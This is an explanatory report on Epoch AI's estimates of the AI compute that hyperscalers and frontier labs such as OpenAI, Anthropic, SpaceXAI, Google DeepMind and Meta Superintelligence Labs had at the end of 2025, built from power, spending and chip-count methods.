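The largest share Epoch AI has reported for a single owner is Google's, at a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. No company can have been close to a majority in early 2024 either. The five hyperscalers together owned 63%, and the four other than Google (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) were buying about 45% of Nvidia's data-centre products. If Nvidia had supplied at least half of the world's AI compute, those four owned more than a fifth of it, which leaves Google with about 40% at most. Google's share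 was probably much lower, because Nvidia had probably supplied well over half.

Shares from before 2023 are unreliable because the data leave out most of Google's chips. Epoch AI marks its TPU estimate for the last quarter of 2022 as incomplete, because the Broadcom accounts it uses begin on 31 October. The chip in that estimate is the TPU v4i, so the data miss several earlier generations. They therefore greatly understate Google's share for 2022 and overstate everyone else's. Google's true share may have been above a quarter in those years, but the data are too incomplete to show this. Epoch AI starts its trend for the five hyperscalers in 2024, because totals based on less than a year of earlier TPU data are unstable.

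### Comparison with Omdia's estimates

Omdia's estimates of 2024 purchases instead rank Microsoft first, with nearly three times as many chips as Google, which is fourth. But Omdia counted Nvidia's Hopper chips, which leaves out Google's TPUs. Without TPUs, Google also has far less than Microsoft in Epoch AI's data, at a little over 1 million H100e, or about a third of Microsoft's total. Both sources therefore indicate that Google leads only because of its own chips.

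This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Epoch AI used Omdia's numbers to make its own estimates. Comparing Omdia with Bloomberg is more informative. When Epoch AI scales Omdia's chip counts to match Bloomberg's overall level, Microsoft accounts for 18% of Nvidia's total revenue by Omdia's count and 19% by Bloomberg's. For Meta the figures are 8.4% and 9.3%, for Amazon 7.4% and 7.5%, and for Google 6.3% and 5.6%. The scaling makes the totals similar, but it doesn't affect how Omdia and Bloomberg each divide the chips among companies.

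Omdia's figures for five buyers add up to only about 1.2 million chips, or 44% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold in 2024. Omdia's total for Nvidia was much lower than Epoch AI's, possibly because it covered only part of the year.

Omdia's estimate for Meta may also be too low. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure of 224,000. Meta never said whether it met that goal, so the real number could be closer to either figure.

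### Why owners' shares mislead about developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table of owners because they rented nearly all of their compute in 2025. Oracle, for example, mainly rents out its AI chips, and its largest cloud customer is OpenAI.

Ranking companies by the AI compute they own can be misleading about how much their own AI labs use. Microsoft had the second-largest stock, but Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's own lab is much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and presumably uses much less compute. Amazon is in a similar position.

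Google's and Meta's frontier labs may get only about half of their parent companies' compute. Much of the rest goes to Google's cloud customers and to both companies' advertising and recommendation systems. Both companies say AI has helped their advertising businesses grow, which gives them a strong reason to keep using chips for it. Epoch AI does not know whether cloud customers, internal labs or other products use the most hyperscaler compute.

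A company can also have more chips available than it owns. Meta began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers.

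## Estimating the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so researchers can't measure their compute by what they own, but they can estimate it from electrical capacity, cloud bills or the data centres each company occupies. Epoch AI bases its OpenAI estimate on power, because OpenAI has published its capacity in gigawatts. SpaceXAI has most of its compute on two campuses, so Epoch AI counts the chips at each site. Anthropic is harder to measure because the most direct figure for the end of 2025 comes from OpenAI, its main competitor.

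| Developer | Main evidence for 2025 | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| SpaceXAI | Chips at known sites | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

The central estimates are medians, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that some of the input ranges are partly guesswork.

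### OpenAI's power

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer reported that the company's computing capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Friar used the figures to argue that OpenAI's revenue grows in step with its compute. No other frontier developer has published a comparable series of capacity figures.

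To get from 1,900 MW to a number of chips, Epoch AI first corrects the power figure. OpenAI apparently rounded it to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true value could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure means IT power and a 10% chance that it covers whole facilities, in which case IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. It also allows for mistakes in OpenAI's own total, with a slight lean towards the true figure being higher. The median factors for these last two corrections are 0.99 and 1.04:

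$$1{,}900\ \text{MW} \times 0.99 \times 1.04 \approx 1{,}950\ \text{MW}$$

OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025. It had made deals to use AMD's chips, Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom, but Epoch AI assumes that none of these had reached a significant scale. Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models each year in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after allowing for the deployment lag. Large cloud contracts typically last about five years, so older chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive.

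The mix matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. The rest of the computing equipment in the building adds about 14%, which brings the total to about 1,453 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore provides:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}453} \approx 688\ \text{H100e from H100s} \qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}090} \times 2.53 \approx 1{,}211\ \text{H100e from GB200s}$$

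By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, plus some A100s from the generation before Hopper. This fleet averages about 892 H100e per megawatt:

$$1{,}950\ \text{MW} \times 892 \approx 1.74\ \text{million H100e}$$

The same method gives about 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 17-fold in two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, because its chips became more efficient.

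A longer deployment lag lowers this estimate because fewer of the chips that started running in 2025 would be Blackwells, so the same number of megawatts would yield less compute. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag alone could put the result 17% below or 16% above the central value.

Misreading what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW would cause a larger error. If the figure covers whole facilities and those facilities have a power usage effectiveness of 1.7, the top of Epoch AI's range, OpenAI had just over a million H100e. Epoch AI considers that surprisingly low, and OpenAI's cloud bills also suggest that it had more.

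### OpenAI's spending

A developer that rents its chips pays for them by the hour, in effect, so its bills provide a second estimate:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{yearly rate of spending at the end of the year}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}}$$

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Neither total can be used directly in the formula, because OpenAI was renting far more chips at the end of each year than at the start. If its spending grew at a steady exponential rate, OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year by the end of December 2025.

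Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the power estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, the median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That is plausible, since SemiAnalysis's surveys from August 2025 suggest $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts, and OpenAI may have signed some of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher. If OpenAI had only 1 million H100e, it would have been paying about $2.75 per H100e-hour, well above the surveyed range, which is a good reason to think that 1.9 GW refers to IT power.

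Leaked accounts offer a rough check on the $16.3 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on OpenAI's audited financial documents, which the Financial Times verified. According to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), the documents show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion towards the cost of serving customers, a total of $16.6 billion. The two figures are less comparable than their closeness suggests, because payments to Microsoft exclude Oracle and CoreWeave and may include things other than compute, but they show that the reported cloud spending is about the right size.

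The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024. The power-based estimate is 384,000 H100e (interval 276,000 to 485,000), and the spending-based estimate is 506,000 (interval 297,000 to 773,000). Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity, while the spending model needs extra assumptions to convert a year's spending into a rate at year-end.

Those assumptions can account for the gap. Steady growth from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion implies that spending was running at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, and 506,000 H100e then corresponds to a price of about $2.30 an hour. The estimate would fall to 384,000 if the rate of spending was about $7.7 billion a year or if the price was about $3 an hour. The lower rate would mean that spending had grown little during 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a tripling of capacity that year. The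 higher price is more plausible, because one-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 before falling to just over $2 in 2024, and OpenAI may still have been paying the older prices for part of its fleet.

Rounding explains only a small part of the gap. If OpenAI's true capacity at the end of 2024 was 0.65 GW instead of 0.6 GW, the power estimate would rise by about 8%. The close agreement for 2025 may be partly luck, because the intervals are wide enough that a gap like the one for 2024 would not have been surprising.

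In its annual report for the year ending in January 2026, Nvidia says an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This may be OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for such disclosures, but Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether this company reached it. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the AI compute Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which is consistent with the disclosure.

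### Anthropic's power

In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity in 2025, compared with OpenAI's own 1.9 GW, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz (2026) gives the same figures and notes that both companies were preparing to go public.

OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was ahead, which gave it a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. It may also have been mistaken. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range for Anthropic of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a median of 1,377 MW. The low end also largely accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's figure referred to facility power. The ranking of the two companies is much more reliable than the exact figure. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because it had raised about 50% more money.

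Epoch AI can't use Nvidia's sales mix for Anthropic, whose fleet combines Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. It estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's power. A Trainium2 chip and its supporting equipment draw about 871 watts, which gives the 754 H100e per megawatt used earlier. Nvidia chips (about 945 H100e per megawatt) and TPUs (about 1,009) are similar enough for Epoch AI to treat them as one group at 977. The average for the whole fleet is then:

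$$0.52 \times 754 + 0.48 \times 977 \approx 861\ \text{H100e per MW}$$

Epoch AI's model gives 865, because it also includes small adjustments for uncertainty in each chip's efficiency. Multiplying by the power gives the published estimate:

$$1{,}377\ \text{MW} \times 865 \approx 1.19\ \text{million H100e}$$

The estimate depends much more on the power figure than on the Trainium share. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Varying only the power across Epoch AI's range, at 865 H100e per megawatt, gives estimates from about 0.86 million to 1.63 million H100e.

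### Project Rainier

The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier's Indiana campus, Anthropic's largest known site, are equivalent to 470,000 H100e. This gives a minimum for Anthropic's compute that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Amazon has another site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says it also houses Trainium chips for Anthropic, but it is less clear that Anthropic is the only user. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium from the two sites.

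In the power model, Trainium2 provides about 540,000 H100e, which falls within that range. But Epoch AI used the size of Project Rainier to choose the 52% share, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The site also provides little evidence about the other 650,000 or so H100e, which would be Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google.

Amazon's own total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 1.2 GW, provides a further check. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using about 58% of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. That is believable because Anthropic is by far the largest user of these chips apart from Amazon itself. If Anthropic were using many more, Amazon would have few left for anyone else.

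### Why Anthropic's spending looks too small

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. But its 1.4 GW of capacity is about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may be based on different accounting.

Company filings published since then allow a better comparison. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, lists $7.33 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 (Dina, 2026, *We must pay Google the difference*). Using this figure raises the ratio only slightly, to 45%. The figure may also include costs other than rented chips.

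Anthropic's filings show that it recorded $2.33 billion of this expense in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That leaves about $5 billion, or 68% of the year's total, for the second half. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it would have spent about 61% of its 2025 total, or $9.9 billion, in the second half. Anthropic's second-half spending was only about half of that estimate, so timing explains only a small part of the difference between the two companies.

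Cheaper chips probably explain more. Amazon and Google can supply Trainium and TPUs without paying Nvidia's profit margin. *Musings on reported cost of compute* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that compute without Nvidia chips might cost up to 25% less per gigawatt. If Anthropic paid 25% less for its entire fleet, half of OpenAI's spending would buy about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity:

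$$\frac{0.50}{0.75} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad 0.67 \times 1.9\ \text{GW} \approx 1.3\ \text{GW}$$

At 865 H100e per megawatt, 1.3 GW is about 1.1 million H100e. With no discount, the estimate is about 0.8 million. The full discount is a generous assumption because some of Anthropic's chips came from Nvidia.

Anthropic's 1.4 GW is about 75% of OpenAI's power, but its 1.19 million H100e is 68% of OpenAI's compute, because Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than OpenAI's chips.

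The spending figures suggest that Anthropic had roughly 0.8 million to 1.1 million H100e, in the lower half of Epoch AI's interval. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's accounts show no sign that OpenAI did so. The median of 1.19 million is still possible, because chips that Anthropic began using in the last weeks of December would count in full towards its year-end capacity but add very little to its 2025 bills.

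For the end of 2024 there is no power figure for Anthropic, so Epoch AI uses spending alone. It starts from reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It assumes that growth was somewhat faster towards the end of 2025, which puts the yearly rate at the end of 2024 at $3.58 billion. The median price is $1.95 per H100e-hour, a little below the market price for H100s, because Anthropic had long contracts and cheaper chips:

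$$\frac{\$3.58\ \text{billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. If growth within 2025 was steady, the newer half-year figures imply a rate nearer $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, which gives about 180,000 H100e at the same price. On either estimate, Anthropic's compute probably grew faster in 2025 than OpenAI's, which rose about 4.5-fold.

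### Counting SpaceXAI's chips

Researchers can count a developer's chips site by site if most of them are in a few identifiable places. This method would work poorly for OpenAI, whose compute was spread across more sites in 2025. OpenAI's only operational campus under Stargate, its data-centre programme with partners, is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus is less powerful than Project Rainier's Indiana campus.

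SpaceX has disclosed many of the chip counts for the two Colossus sites, and Epoch AI combines these disclosures with satellite images to estimate when each phase started running.

| Phase | Chips | Online | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | 100,000 Hopper | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, second phase | 100,000 Hopper | by February 2025 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1, later addition | 30,000 Blackwell | by the end of 2025 | 76,000 |
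| Colossus 2, first phase | 110,000 GB200 | by October 2025 | 278,000 |
| Total before the next phase | | | 554,000 |
| Colossus 2, second phase | 110,000 GB300 | by April 2026 | 278,000 |

The main uncertainty for the end of 2025 is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. In its filings, SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of capacity for 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of December. Epoch AI's satellite-based model includes only the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as of January 2026, so it gives a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase was running by the end of December.

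SpaceX's 1.0 GW figure also provides a rough check on the chip counts. At the wattages used in the OpenAI model, the chips in all five phases would draw about 830 MW of IT power. The difference could be cooling, if SpaceX's figure covers the whole facility, or the computing equipment could need more power than Epoch AI assumes. An error of 100,000 or more in the number of Blackwell chips would be harder to reconcile with SpaceX's figure.

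The estimate also includes compute outside the two sites. In 2024 SpaceXAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle, and it may well have kept using them, since big cloud contracts often run for several years. SpaceX's IPO filing shows that its spending on "infrastructure" and "cloud computing" for AI rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, though much of that probably went to networking and buildings at Colossus. Epoch AI estimates total cloud spending of $1 billion to $2 billion for the year, which would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 per H100e-hour. The model uses a wider range of 30,000 to 120,000, with a median of 61,000.

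Epoch AI has published two totals for SpaceXAI. Its announcement of 9 September 2026 gives 615,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000, while its methodology gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The Epoch AI changelog has only one entry, for the first release on 3 September, so it doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is the second phase of Colossus 2. Without it, the central values add up to exactly the lower figure:

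$$554{,}000 + 61{,}000 = 615{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

Allowing for a one-in-three chance that some of those chips were running would raise the median and extend the top of the interval, and the methodology's result differs in both of these ways. The 635,000 figure is better because the methodology shows every step of the published model behind it. The two values differ by only 3%, and both fall within Epoch AI's May estimate of 600,000 to 700,000.

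The same method gives SpaceXAI 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were running by then, along with perhaps two-thirds of the next 100,000, and Epoch AI adds about 34,000 H100e for other sites and cloud services. By these estimates, SpaceXAI had about as much compute as Anthropic at the start of 2025 and roughly half as much as Anthropic by the end of the year.

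SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval of the three, from about 8% below the median to 24% above it, because Epoch AI can trace most of its compute to specific chips in specific buildings, and because no other developer used those sites in 2025. SpaceX has since begun renting part of the sites to other developers, so from 2026 a count of the chips at Colossus no longer shows how much compute SpaceXAI can use.

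### Models that cloud companies serve

Epoch AI's totals exclude the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, but include the chips cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's Claude. Whether to count such chips depends on how a developer's total is defined, and the choice affects the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic differently.

One argument for including the chips that Microsoft uses for OpenAI's models is that they do the same job as OpenAI's own inference chips. OpenAI uses part of its own fleet to serve customers because that brings in money, and before 2026 Microsoft's chips brought in money for OpenAI too. But OpenAI couldn't move those chips to research, and it earned less from them because it booked only 20% of the revenue. The case for counting them became weaker in April 2026, when the two companies changed their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving a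 share of this revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's chips might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, raising it from 1.74 million to about 2.2 million H100e. In May it gave an upper limit of 50%, which would make the total about 2.6 million. That limit seems reasonable. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI judged that Microsoft probably spent less on running OpenAI's models for its own products than OpenAI spent on inference, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue. If Microsoft still spent less in 2025, when inference used about half of OpenAI's compute, its chips would have added less than 50%.

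OpenAI's 1.9 GW may already include these chips, though Epoch AI thinks it probably doesn't. If it does, and the chips equal 25% of OpenAI's other compute, OpenAI itself had only about 1.4 million H100e.

To estimate how much of Anthropic's total goes to serving Claude through cloud companies, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Anthropic passes on to them, reportedly $360 million in 2025, or about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. The cloud companies reportedly receive around half of the gross margin on these sales. If that margin is between 40% and 80%, they receive 20% to 40% of the sales, which would put the sales at $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates these sales at roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Claude.

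Serving Claude through cloud companies accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than of its revenue, because most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. In September, Epoch AI concluded that this took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. In May, it had counted the chips used for this as an addition of roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. The September estimate is more convincing because it uses reported payments and follows Anthropic's accounting.

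Following each company's accounting makes the estimates easier to compare with its reported spending, but it also makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it would under a single rule. Epoch AI's medians are 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI, a ratio of 68%. Leaving out the compute that cloud companies use to serve either developer's models would lower Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million and the ratio to 61%. If that compute were included for both and added 25% to OpenAI's total, the ratio would be 55%.

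## Estimating the compute of labs inside Google and Meta

Researchers know roughly how much compute Google and Meta own, but neither company publishes how much of it goes to its frontier lab. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) are therefore the least certain among the five frontier developers. Epoch AI says its DeepMind figure "involves significant guesswork".

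Both estimates start with the parent company's chips, subtract those not yet running, and multiply the rest by the lab's share. The table shows medians for the end of 2025 in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets. Because each figure is the median of many simulated results, multiplying the rows does not give exactly the lab's total.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
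| Compute the parent owned | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85) | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84) |
| Part already running | 69% (55–88%) | 74% (62–91%) |
| Parent's running compute | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29) |
| Lab's share of it | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Compute rented from others | none counted | 0.09 million (0–0.28) |
| Lab's compute | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

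A smaller part of Google's fleet was running because it grew faster in 2025, so more of its chips were new.

### Google DeepMind

Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, uses about half of Google's AI compute. DeepMind's models account for part of that half, because Cloud runs Gemini for its business customers. The other half covers DeepMind's research, consumer products that use Gemini, and everything else Google does with AI. Epoch AI therefore calculates DeepMind's share of the total as:

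$$\text{DeepMind's share} = c \times d_{\text{cloud}} + (1 - c) \times d_{\text{internal}}$$

Here *c* is Cloud's share of Google's AI compute, and the two *d* terms are DeepMind's shares of the Cloud half and the internal half. With Epoch AI's medians:

$$0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

Multiplying by 3.42 million gives the published 1.58 million H100e, apart from rounding. About 0.6 million of this runs Gemini for Cloud customers. The remaining 0.97 million or so is for research and for consumer products, such as the Gemini app and AI-written answers in Google Search.

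The 50% comes from Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent, Alphabet. She told a Morgan Stanley conference that Google expected to allocate around half of its computing capacity to Cloud in 2025. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), she said "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to Cloud in 2026. She did not say whether she was measuring chips, power or money. She was answering a question about capital spending, so she may have meant new capacity rather than all of Google's capacity.

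These ambiguities matter little, because changing Cloud's share from 45% to 55% lowers DeepMind's only from 47% to 45%. DeepMind's shares of the Cloud and internal halves matter much more, and Google has published neither. Raising DeepMind's share of the Cloud half from 20% to 60%, roughly Epoch AI's range, raises the estimate from 1.3 million to 2.0 million H100e. Raising its share of the internal half from 40% to 80% has almost the same effect.

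There is no Cloud split for the end of 2024 either, so Epoch AI uses a single share of 44%, with an interval of 25% to 76%. That gives DeepMind 420,000 H100e (214,000 to 775,000). DeepMind's compute grew almost fourfold in 2025, but nearly all of the increase comes from the growth of Google's fleet, so it isn't evidence that Google gave DeepMind a larger share.

### Gemini's part of Google Cloud

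Epoch AI thinks Gemini used less than half of Cloud's compute at the end of 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sold more AI to businesses than Google did. Anthropic probably ran all its inference on less than 1 million H100e, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than 1 million, or about 58% of Cloud's compute. This supports the top of Epoch AI's range but gives little reason to choose 35% as the median.

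Gemini's traffic would be a more direct measure if Google also published how much compute that traffic takes. In February 2026, Alphabet said its models were processing over 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute for customers using them directly through its programming interface, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. But it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, so traffic can grow quickly without a matching increase in compute.

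A statement from July 2026 suggests a higher share. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that even for most cloud customers Google was using its chips "mainly for serving our models" (Haranas, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*, 2026). Taken literally, that would put DeepMind's share of Cloud compute above 50%. But his examples included Vertex AI, a Google service that also runs Anthropic's Claude, and he was speaking about mid-2026, so his remark is weak evidence about the end of 2025.

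### Alphabet's spending on research

Alphabet's accounts include a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which the company says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. It also includes some legal, staffing and charitable costs. The total was $16.76 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that AI research accounted for $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute.

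If Google also spent 42% of its research budget on compute, a budget of $17.5 billion would include about $7.4 billion for chips. Google's costs are lower than OpenAI's, because it designs most of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts them at under $1 per H100e-hour. At $1, the budget would pay for:

$$\frac{\$7.4\ \text{billion}}{\$1 \times 8{,}760} \approx 840{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

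That would be for research alone. The 57% share gives DeepMind about 970,000 H100e for research and consumer products together, which leaves little for the Gemini app's 750 million monthly users. The spending figures therefore suggest that DeepMind's share of the internal half was higher than 57%.

The spending figures do not provide a useful upper limit. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's internal cost for a TPUv7 at $1.03 an hour, or about $0.45 per H100e-hour. At that price, $7.4 billion would pay for 1.9 million H100e for a year, more than the entire internal half. The actual number could be lower, because most of Google's TPUs in 2025 were older models that may have cost more per unit of computing power, and Google may have spent a smaller part of its research budget on compute than OpenAI did.

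### Advertising, and the 40% estimate

Google's other uses of AI suggest a lower share for DeepMind. Its advertising business earns about as much as Meta's, and Meta may use around 0.8 million H100e to choose posts and advertisements. If Google needed the same amount, about 0.9 million of the 1.7 million H100e it uses internally would be left for DeepMind, or just over half. Maps, translation and self-driving cars would reduce that further. The figure for Meta is uncertain, but the comparison makes a share far above 57% hard to believe.

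SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. This does not fit well with Ashkenazi's statement. SemiAnalysis notes that the Cloud division's accounts leave out DeepMind's training costs, so this compute would presumably have to come from the internal half:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 80\%$$

Training alone would then use about 1.37 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's research and consumer inference combined. Only about 340,000 would remain for consumer versions of Gemini, advertising, YouTube recommendations and all other internal work. The two figures may measure compute differently or refer to different dates. If they conflict, Ashkenazi's is more credible because she has access to Google's records.

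The spending figures point above 57% and the advertising comparison slightly below it, so Epoch AI's median is a reasonable compromise.

### Who gets Google's chips in 2026

Pichai says that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for Google's compute and that this costs Google some short-term revenue. He repeated this in an October interview, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), but did not say how much capacity research receives.

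In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, SemiAnalysis analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue instead that Google Cloud has won an internal contest for compute. They estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic. They say Google also rents Anthropic hundreds of thousands of TPUs on long contracts that prevent DeepMind from taking them back.

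The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity that its own researchers are queueing* describes a Bloomberg report that DeepMind researchers compete for access to TPUs. This could be true even if Pichai is right about priorities, because Google may give its main Gemini training runs what they need while more speculative projects wait. The reported competition also doesn't show how much compute DeepMind asks for.

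A TPU sold to Anthropic leaves Google's fleet, so there is less compute to divide, while a rented TPU stays in the fleet but lowers DeepMind's share of the Cloud half. Despite these deals, Ibarra and colleagues do not expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than DeepMind until 2029.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

At the end of 2025, Meta had about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million H100e of AMD chips. About 1.72 million H100e of this total were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of that running compute to MSL. Most of the rest runs the recommendation systems for Facebook and Instagram.

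These systems need a lot of compute because they are large transformers, the same type of neural network as a language model. Meta trains them on thousands of chips. They also support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Time spent on Facebook rose 5% in a year, and time spent watching videos on Instagram rose 30%. Epoch AI notes that Meta attributes much of this growth to AI recommendations.

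In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", including recommendations, rather than generative AI. This sounds as if MSL must have received less than half of the AI chips, but core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of all capital spending went on AI and 51% went to the core business. The 30% unrelated to AI would all count as core business, so recommendations would need only another 21%. Their share of AI spending would be:

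$$\frac{51\% - 30\%}{70\%} = 30\%$$

Generative AI could then have received up to 70% of the AI spending. It could also have received far less than half, since Meta did not say how large a majority the core business would get.

Outside estimates are closer to an even split. Commentators on a mid-2025 podcast estimated in passing that recommendations used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to MSL. Those additions made up about 1.5 million of the 2.31 million H100e Meta owned at the end of the year. MSL's overall share would be about 48% if it also had 45% of the older chips, and about 32% if it had none of them. Epoch AI's median of 52% is slightly high by this measure, unless Meta also moved older chips to MSL.

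### Meta's turn towards frontier AI

Meta was training large language models before it created MSL in 2025. It used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, and by the end of that year it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. That cluster is the main evidence for the lab's compute at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 562,000 H100e running and that 45% of this went to frontier AI, or 248,000 H100e (124,000 to 480,000). The cluster alone would have been about 18% of the compute Meta had running.

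In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from other labs and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute" and the most compute per researcher. These moves are good evidence that MSL's share was rising, but we can't calculate a total from the promise because Meta has not said whom it counts as a researcher. Much of the change also came late in the year, when most of the chips for 2025 were already ordered or installed.

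Epoch AI assigns to MSL all the compute that Meta began renting in late 2025. The reported deals, including one with a cloud company called Nebius, would cost about $7 billion to $8 billion a year in full operation. Little of this capacity was running by December 2025. Even in the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the eventual rate. Epoch AI uses a median of $1.06 billion a year for all the deals and a price of $1.34 per H100e-hour:

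$$\frac{\$1.06\ \text{billion}}{\$1.34 \times 8{,}760} \approx 90{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

There is a one-in-four chance in the model that none of the rented compute was running yet.

### Where frontier AI ends

Some of Google's and Meta's computing jobs would be hard to classify even with a complete list of them. Epoch AI counts frontier AI and basic AI research, including running the labs' models in other teams' products. It excludes core business systems such as advertising recommendations, and it has no general rule for other uses such as video generation.

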